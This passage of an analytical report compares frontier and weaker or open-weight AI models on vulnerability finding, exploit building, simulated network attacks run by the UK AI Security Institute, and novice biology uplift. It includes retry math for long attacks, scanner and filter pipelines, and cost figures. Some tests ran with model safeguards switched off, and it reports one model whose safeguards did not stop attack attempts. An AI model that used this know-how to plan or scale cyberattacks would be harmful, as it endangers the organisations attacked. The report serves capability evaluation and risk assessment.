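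| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | AISLE |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | – | 2 of 3 | AISLE |

On the same file, GPT-5.4 succeeded in two of eight runs in Semgrep's test and in all three runs with the scanner. Scoring explains some of these differences, because Semgrep credited only the finding a model put first, while the scanner reports every finding that survives review. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight runs, but never as its first finding. GPT-5.4, however, missed the function entirely in six runs, so the scanner's briefing and prompts probably helped it. Experts in memory errors wrote those prompts after Anthropic had described the flaw.

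The failures don't prove that the models lack the ability, because a model that finds a flaw only occasionally can easily miss it in three attempts. Anthropic's own search used many runs in parallel.

Small models looked better in *Will It Mythos?* (swelljoe, 2026), which tested models on nine flaws from Anthropic's public list of Mythos's finds. It gave each model the file containing the flaw, access to the rest of the code and no other hint. GPT-5.5 found four of the nine with one run per flaw. One of Google's small open-weight Gemma 4 models also found four, although server crashes gave it some extra attempts. When told what to look for, several models could recognize all nine.

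All of these sets contain only flaws that Mythos had already found, so Mythos automatically gets a perfect score. A set built from another system's discoveries could make Mythos look just as weak. None of these studies ran Mythos, so they can't show how often it would find a given flaw in one attempt.

Semgrep ran such a comparison in August 2026, on a different kind of flaw. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers four codebases with 144 known access-control flaws, which let users reach data that belongs to others. Mythos found 20 of them, or 13.9%, and 80% of its reports were correct. The open-weight GLM-5.2 found 16.0%, and 82.6% of its reports were correct. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna found 34.5% for $3.35 a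 run.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to Mythos. Semgrep could use it only inside Anthropic's security product, which searches for many kinds of flaws at once. Semgrep also used a different method to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws. Still, the 13.9% result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos finds every kind of flaw better than other models. Weaker models spotted the simple FreeBSD flaw and many access-control flaws. On the OpenBSD flaw, only models that were given the right function produced reasonably complete answers.

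### Telling flawed code from sound code

Soon after AISLE published its first tests, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the flaw had been fixed. AISLE then tested the models on the old and fixed versions, usually three times each. Every model found the flaw in the old version every time. On the fixed version, only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Qwen3 32B was right twice and Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, once. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in all three runs.

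Those last three models gave the same verdict on both versions, so a user could not tell from the verdict alone whether the code was flawed. A program that printed "vulnerable" for every input would also have scored eight out of eight on AISLE's original test. Unlike such a program, the models described the actual flaw and mostly got its arithmetic right.

AISLE's scanner largely solved this problem for this one flaw. With the scanner's rounds of review, GPT-OSS-20b cleared the corrected file in all three runs, but it missed the real flaw in one of three. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, describes an outside rerun of the scanner on a larger target of about 50 FreeBSD files. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b, each failed to report the flaw on the first run. In repeat runs, Gemma caught it in all 17 scans of the affected file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived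 review in 11 of 14 tries.

False alarms were a more lasting problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings that had passed review. When clearbluejar checked them against the code, only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw that Mythos had found. Adding a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code cut the 30 findings to five. In a separate test, that stage kept the real FreeBSD flaw all five times. All of this work cost about $12.

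Mythos seems to need less filtering. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg wrote that his team accepted one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos listed as confirmed in the curl scan. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. But the scan report also described about twenty bugs, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. One reason is that Mythos can often build a working attack, which proves that a flaw is real. A weaker model that can't do this needs more help from software or people to check its findings.

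Open-weight models have caught up on one part of confirmation. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program using a flaw it has already been told about. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in tests by its developer, Z.ai, slightly above the 83.8% of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Z.ai delayed releasing the model's parameters because of the cybersecurity risk. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, so similar scores may hide a real difference in ability.

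### Choosing where to look

Anthropic first had a model rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. AISLE's scanner skips this step and scans every file. Its default model, GPT-5.4-nano, is cheap enough that AISLE ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Together, that scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs cost under $100.

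This is better evidence for small models than the rediscovery of a published flaw, because nobody had told AISLE what to look for. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one new bug. AISLE also reported a memory error about 26 years old. The FreeBSD security team had not yet decided how severe it was when Fort wrote. When given the right file, each of the six models in the study detected that error in at least two of three runs.

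Because the scanner read everything, the small model didn't have to choose where to look, but people and other software later had to judge which of its reports were correct. Hundreds of findings survived the scanner's own review. AISLE's staff took the 30 to 40 with the scanner's highest confidence ratings and examined them with coding assistants.

The approach also misses flaws. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 that AISLE's full system had found in the encryption library OpenSSL. Flaws that depend on how several files interact are especially hard to find, as swelljoe also noticed. On heavily reviewed code, reading may be the wrong method altogether. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how a stronger model, searching the compression library zlib, judged that reading the source was a poor use of its budget. It instead built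 tools for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks it. Earlier models with the same goal had tended to read the code and flag whatever looked suspicious. A weaker model would probably have needed people to supply the fuzzing strategy.

### Building an exploit

The evidence that Mythos Preview has a lead is strongest for building exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

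The difference was larger on ExploitBench, the set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos took full control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 with one or two. Anthropic reports that Mythos also beat every other model the company evaluated on two more tests of exploit building.

AISLE only asked its models to reason about how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They identified suitable general techniques, but none proposed Mythos's solution to the hardest part. Some suggested alternatives, which AISLE didn't test. Fort agrees that Mythos may be distinctly more capable here and expects the gap to narrow if the open models get tools. That is plausible, but AISLE's models only produced plans, which are much weaker evidence than working exploits.

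There is no good evidence yet that small models could do the exploitation stage. This matters because one way to reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity is to automate both finding and exploiting useful flaws. A group of small models that only found flaws would not meet that description. Mythos lost its lead five months later, when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but Astra was also a new frontier model, not a small one.

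### Flaws found in real software

Both sides cite counts of flaws in real products, but these counts don't settle the dispute. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox fixed in April, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them, so Epoch AI considers the practical gain in finding flaws unclear.

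Curl was a harder target because other tools had searched it first. In less than a year before Mythos scanned it, AISLE's system and two other AI scanners had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found issues to any "particular higher or more advanced degree" than those tools. He also acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

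In June 2026, Fort wrote in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's full system matched Mythos at finding unknown flaws. This was the company's broadest claim, but it did not extend to writing exploits. By then, AISLE had been credited with more than 200 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. In FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic were credited with three each over the same period, and AISLE found its three after Anthropic's showcase flaw had been fixed. In the April release of OpenSSL, AISLE was credited with five and Anthropic with one, which was also among AISLE's five.

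A result from August is cleaner because AISLE couldn't have chosen a favorable comparison after the fact. Before AISLE searched curl, Stenberg had publicly announced that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had found nothing more to report in it. AISLE then sent in 29 reports, and curl's team soon accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, as Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

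These results show that Mythos missed real flaws that another system could find, but they are much weaker evidence about small models. AISLE describes the models behind its record only as widely available or derived from open ones, and Fort had written in April that they included Anthropic's. We also can't tell from public credits how much each company spent or how hard it searched a given program, so AISLE may simply have put more effort into OpenSSL and curl.

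### How much came from the models

Semgrep's August benchmark gives the most direct comparison between changing the model and changing the software around it, called the scaffold. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in three different scaffolds, one of them Semgrep's own product, the share of flaws it found varied by a factor of 6.5. In the worst of the three, it found fewer flaws than Mythos. Among the models that ran with only a standard prompt, the share ranged from 6.7% to 38.2%, a factor of 5.7. These results show that both the model and the scaffold matter a great deal, but 6.5 and 5.7 are too close to support Semgrep's conclusion that the scaffold matters more, especially since Semgrep sells one.

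How much the model matters, compared with the people and software supporting it, also depends on the flaw. For the FreeBSD flaw, people and software made most of the difference. Kimi K2 found it every time when AISLE supplied the function and never when David and Gervais supplied the file. The model mattered more for harder flaws. In David and Gervais's study, all three models had the same prompts and tools, but GPT-5.5 found two of the six assigned flaws and Kimi K2 found none. Mythos also had a good deal of help from Anthropic's software, which ranked the files, ran many copies of the model and checked their reports. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give Mythos and several small models the same scaffold, the same unsearched code and the same budget.

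The system that AISLE credits with much of the success in finding vulnerabilities is software, so it is easy to copy. This weakens the reassurance sometimes drawn from AISLE's argument, that a small model alone is not very dangerous. AISLE has published its scanner and clearbluejar has published the extra filter, so anyone can now use the expertise built into both, with models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Someone still has to judge which of the remaining reports are real. clearbluejar teaches courses on finding vulnerabilities and AISLE's reviewers do it for a living, but none of the tests gave a novice the same tools.

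## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of larger budgets and long attacks

After finding a flaw and building an exploit for it, someone attacking a company often still has to move through its network, and one failed step can end the attempt. The best public evidence on how weaker models do in such long attacks comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models on short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks it calls cyber ranges.

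Most of the Institute's experiments increase the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt, rather than the number of attempts. In a long attempt, a model can notice that something has failed and try another way while keeping what it has already learned and achieved, whereas a fresh attempt starts from nothing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared using a fixed budget for one long attempt with splitting it among separate attempts, on software, mathematics, medical and general-knowledge tests. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps the results of its earlier actions. A network under attack is such an environment.

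### What more tokens buy

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular raised the limits on their private hacking tests far above the usual levels, to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b·log₂(tokens).

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At the same rate, getting from 30% to 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, for a total budget of about 650 million tokens.

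The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. An evaluator who stops at 2 million tokens may therefore save a few dollars per run but misjudge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks, it first fell as the token limit rose, then increased because the extra tokens only prolonged some runs that were already beyond recovery. Someone who can afford many attempts should set the limit where the cost per success is lowest, and start a new attempt whenever one reaches that limit without succeeding.

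How much a larger budget helps also depends on whether the model learns if its answers are correct. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks, telling them either whether each submitted answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 15.5 percentage points with feedback on correctness and 8.3 without it. Even the 8.3-point gain overstates what a user would get, because the score counted any correct answer the model submitted, including those it later replaced.

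Larger token budgets barely improved scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored against criteria written by doctors. All six models leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget of 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* cites HealthBench as a case where feedback is weak or absent. Weak feedback can't be the whole explanation, since the gain was still only about half a point when the models were given their score after every answer. Hacking tasks are at the other extreme for feedback, because the result of an attempt usually shows at once whether the model has gained access.

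### Newer models gain more from a larger budget

In AISI's hacking tests, extra budget helped strong models more than weak ones. Older models leveled off early, while those released since about November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. This suggests that repetition won't let weak models catch up.

AISI expresses this through a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of models at the current frontier from about 2 hours to 14. The gap between them grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio hardly changed, from 3 to 3.5. The 14 hours may also be an extrapolation, since the longest task AISI had in May took 12 hours. Better evidence that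 newer models gain more from a larger budget is the trend across frontier models of the past year, which AISI found to be about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

To find where the improvement came from, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. On all six benchmarks they analyzed, including 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, newer models had more tasks within reach, and on five they also solved the tasks within reach more consistently. In hacking, both improvements were largest on the hardest tasks. Repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model's inconsistency, but not for the tasks beyond its reach, which account for much of the newer models' advantage.

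A larger budget can widen the gap between two models on tasks that leave both room to improve. The coding tests by Suvarna and colleagues seem to conflict with this, because 32 attempts narrowed the gap between a small model and GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 had solved 92% of the easier set by then, and any gap in percentage points must shrink as the stronger model approaches 100%. Two models with similar scores in a low-budget test may perform very differently with a larger budget, so low-budget scores are poor evidence that a weak model is nearly as dangerous as a strong one.

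Although newer models did better on average, AISI mentions that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An older model could still be worth adding to a pool for those tasks.

### Ten times the budget or a newer model

AISI's best-known network, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps and begins after the attacker has gained initial access. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, then raised the estimate to about 20. The network has deliberate weaknesses, nobody defends it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

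*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's first study of the network, provides data for comparing the gain from a larger budget with the gain from a newer model. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8, a difference of 8.1 steps. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, which would be at most one extra step for GPT-4o and 5.8 for Opus 4.6.

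Progress rose with the logarithm of the budget here too. If each tenfold increase added one step, GPT-4o would need about eight increases, or a hundred million times as many tokens, to get as far as Opus 4.6 did with 10 million. That extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it shows how little repetition helps a model that far behind. A larger budget can make up more of the gap between models of similar age. Opus 4.6 came out 18 months after GPT-4o, with several generations in between, and a tenfold budget may well be worth as much as one generation.

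In that study, the best single run reached 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network in April 2026, and by May a later version had completed it in six of ten attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. At that rate, GPT-5.5 has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, about the same as the later Mythos version's 60% chance in one. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for a model's lower success rate when both models are able to finish.

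A larger budget was not enough for earlier models. No model that AISI tested finished the network with fewer than 30 million tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped making progress well before its 100 million ran out. Earlier models also did worse than later ones on AISI's second network, where the task is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models of February 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third, while the later version of Mythos completed all seven in three of ten attempts.

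### How far behind open-weight models are

Among weaker models, repetition matters most for open-weight ones, because anyone can run them as often as they like without a developer watching. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

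AISI obtained these figures by finding the closed model that an open model matched and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. That token limit is low, but AISI found the same matches with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether models stall like this because they lack the skill for the next step or because they lose track of a long plan.

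A lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability when frontier models improve quickly. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will make a similar jump.

Part of the answer came within weeks. On July 23, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later released its parameters, according to the news site TechInformed. The 32-step network now gives this picture:

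| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps completed or reached | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with the largest gain AISI reports | 100 million | 15.6 | none |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (June 2026) | 100 million | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July 2026) | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
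| Most capable US models as of July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's single success came only about three months after the first completion by any model. If its true success rate is 10%, nine attempts have a 61% chance of including a success, which again matches one attempt by Mythos. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. At 0.3%, nine attempts would have less than a 3% chance of including a success, while at 45%, two attempts would be enough to match one by Mythos.

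Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. On ExploitBench, it never took full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the most capable models did so with 20 of the 41 flaws on average. It presumably completed the network anyway because the weaknesses planted there don't require such difficult exploits.

Repeated runs are more attractive with some open models because they are cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one run of Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average than Sonnet 4.5, the model that had stopped making progress. If all 71 runs stall at about the same step, the extra runs don't help. AISI did not try handing the attack to a different model when the first one stalled, which would have been the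 most direct test of a pool.

### The hardest network

By late 2026 the 32-step network had become too easy for the best models, and AISI had built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in.

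AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

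The conditions favored the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public versions. Automated security controls were running, but no security team watched the network or responded. AISI also accidentally gave the models too much access to internal systems at the start. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker who already has a foothold. But they had no internet access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

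GPT-5.6 Sol's failures matter more to the question of weaker models than the successes do. OpenAI had rated Sol High for cybersecurity, one level below Astra's Critical rating, and AISI says the network result supports the Critical rating for both Astra models. Repeated attempts did not enable Sol, a model below the Critical threshold, to do what the models above that threshold do every time.

Sol's failures don't prove that it would never succeed. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A small number of failures is also consistent with a low success rate. If Sol succeeded in 5% of attempts, there would be a 54% chance that 12 attempts all failed, but a 95% chance that at least one of 60 succeeded. If each attempt cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run did, 60 would cost about $10,000. A novice might not spend that much, but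 a criminal group or a government easily could.

### Ten steps in a row

An invented attack with ten steps shows when this kind of persistence pays. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing each step, and a failure at any step means starting again from the beginning. All ten steps succeed together with probability 0.5¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts. The number of full attempts n needed for an even chance of success satisfies

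(1 − 1/1,024)ⁿ = 0.5,

which gives n ≈ 710.

Now suppose the model can see whether a step worked and retry a failed step without losing its earlier progress. Each step then takes two tries on average, so the whole attack takes about 20, even though the model is no better at any step than before. In the first case, the model needs 2,046 tries at individual steps on average to get ten successes in a row, about a hundred times as many, even if it restarts the attack as soon as a step fails.

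The advantage of a stronger model depends heavily on which case applies:

| Chance of success at each step | All ten in a row | Full attempts for an even chance | Average step attempts with checking and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 2 | 11 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 25 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 710 | 20 |
| 50% on nine steps, 1% on one | 0.002% | about 35,500 | 118 |
| 50% on nine steps, 0% on one | 0% | never succeeds | never succeeds |

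Without retries, the 50% model needs 355 times as many attempts as the 90% model. With retries, it needs less than twice as many steps, so a cheap model could easily be better value. Repetition can therefore help a weak model complete a long attack if the model has some chance of completing every step, it can detect whether each step has worked, and failures do little to set back the attack.

A second model can help at that point. If it has a 50% chance of success at the step where the first has a 1% chance, using it for that step alone reduces the average number of step attempts from 118 to 20.

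The simulated networks are closer to the case with retries, since a model can try again within a run without losing its earlier gains. That probably explains why progress on them rises steadily with the token budget. Because a model can retry, one that stops advancing with tens of millions of tokens left probably faces something it cannot do, or can do only very rarely.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy looks like a case of this kind. Sol was nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's short tasks, averaging 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra scored 100% on both. If an attack consisted of ten such tasks without retries, Sol would complete it 54% of the time at a 94% success rate per task and 20% of the time at 85%. With retries, it would almost always succeed. Ordinary slips at familiar tasks therefore don't explain why it failed every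 time. AISI observed both Astra models doing original security research, in which they formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools. It had not seen this before in its networks. Some step in Zero Energy may have required research of this kind that Sol couldn't do.

Real networks are less forgiving, because a failed step may alert someone. Let d be the chance that a failure leads defenders to end the attack. A model that succeeds with probability p at each try then gets past the step with probability

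p / (p + d(1 − p)).

If defenders react to 10% of failures (d = 10%), a model with a 50% chance of success at each try completes all ten steps in 39% of attacks, and a model with a 90% chance completes them in 90%. If defenders react to half of all failures, the figures fall to 1.7% and 58%. Active defense therefore removes much of the benefit a weak model gets from retrying. The 32-step network and Zero Energy had no active defense, so both were about as favorable to persistence as a long attack can be. GLM-5.2 still stalled on the 32-step network, and Sol still failed on Zero Energy.

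## Several models used together in biology and medicine

The main biological threshold describes what a person with little scientific training can do with a model's help, whereas most cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, which evaluators can test by running it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found versions of the biological threshold in the frameworks of all six companies it compared. Amazon and Meta also ask whether such a person could succeed reliably or consistently, so one success in a hundred attempts would not count. The Forum adds that information alone may not be enough, because a person also needs a laboratory and materials.

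### The laboratory as checker

A computer can test a hundred candidate programs in minutes. If testing one piece of laboratory advice takes a week, testing a hundred one after another takes almost two years.

A failed experiment is also hard to interpret, because the advice may have been wrong or the person may have carried it out badly. Let q be the chance that the advice is right, and h the chance that this person succeeds in one try with right advice. If wrong advice never works and the tries are independent, the chance that the advice was right after n failures is

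q(1 − h)ⁿ / (q(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − q).

With q = 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of success with right advice (h) | Chance the advice was right after one failure | After three failures | Failures needed to bring it below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 5 |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 28 |

A skilled person can discard bad advice after two failures, while a beginner needs 28 failures to do so. Getting more candidate answers from more models would therefore help a beginner less than a skilled person.

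Automation may weaken this limit. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, while people did the bench work and judged the results. A robot that follows instructions the same way each time would make failures more informative, but experiments with living cells would still take days.

### Novices at a computer

Two studies from February 2026 let novices use several models at once. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten had non-science backgrounds and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of the two conditions. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

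Participants with AI access were free to use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. They were a little over 17% accurate, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5.

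The novices with models did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long task for which both groups received the key research paper, which left less for a model to add. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, the novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the internet-only group and 22.2% for experts without AI. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90.

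Models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology methods, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. So an evaluator who tests only the model may overestimate what a novice can achieve with it, even when the novice has several models to choose from.

### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by METR (2026). The post's author then worked with Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, to test whether novices could turn such knowledge into laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting study, the largest randomized trial of its kind.

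The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (77 people). The second group could switch between models or use several at once, and the models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

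Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models greatly reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

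Results on the individual tasks show some sign of a benefit from AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more participants reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

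Records of how participants worked suggest why the benefit was small. For one task, participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but took about as long to request the right ones because the models often gave them wrong details. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful.

These novices had better ways to check their work than someone working in secret would have. They had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts, and for one task an outside company that analyzed their samples within 24 hours. They also didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one process. Still, few of them completed the tasks, far fewer than the 12% with the internet and 27% with AI that specialists and people with strong forecasting records had predicted. Even if a future trial found that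 AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak only to double, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and concludes that models may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This fits the difference in checking, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and measures of success.

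### The missing comparison

Neither study shows whether several models help novices more than the best of those models would alone. Both compared novices who had a choice of models with novices who had none, and neither included a group limited to a single model.

In the laboratory trial, OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. These totals for the whole group don't show whether individual participants used models from more than one company. The trial's logs do record which models each person used, but people who consult several models may also be more careful or more stuck than the rest, so comparing their results with other participants' might not isolate the effect of using several models.

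Comparing different studies doesn't work either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared one unreleased Amazon model with ordinary internet search. Novices wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded them without knowing who had used the model. The study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological plans. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a large benefit in biology with several models, but their study used different models and scored answers to questions rather than attack plans.

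A laboratory trial of the missing comparison, between one model and several, would have to be large. Suppose one model gives half the benefit seen in cell culture, so that about 62% of people succeed with one model and 69% with several. An 80% chance of detecting that difference with the same kind of one-sided test would require about 600 people in each group, eight times as many as Active Site had.

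A cheaper study could adapt a design from Gupta and colleagues, in which some participants wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. To measure the value of a second model, people could do a harmless task with one model and then revise their work with another. A comparison group would need to spend the same extra time with the first model. Gupta and colleagues had no group that revised without AI, so some of the improvement they measured could have come simply from having a second day to work on the plan.

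The benefit of adding specialized models is also unmeasured. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests how well general language models operate protein-design models, but it does not test how much this helps people with different levels of expertise, which it leaves for future work.

Both multi-model studies used the strongest models of mid-2025, which now count as weaker ones. Some models that people can now download, such as GLM-5.2, are probably at least as capable in general, though not necessarily in biology. The studies are therefore more relevant to groups of weaker models now than when the participants did the tasks.

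### What nine models missed in oncology

Medicine offers better evidence on whether different models lack the same knowledge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 questions about cancer treatment. Of these, 1,586 came from US treatment guidelines and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. Coverage grew as follows:

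| Models | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best single model | 34.2% |
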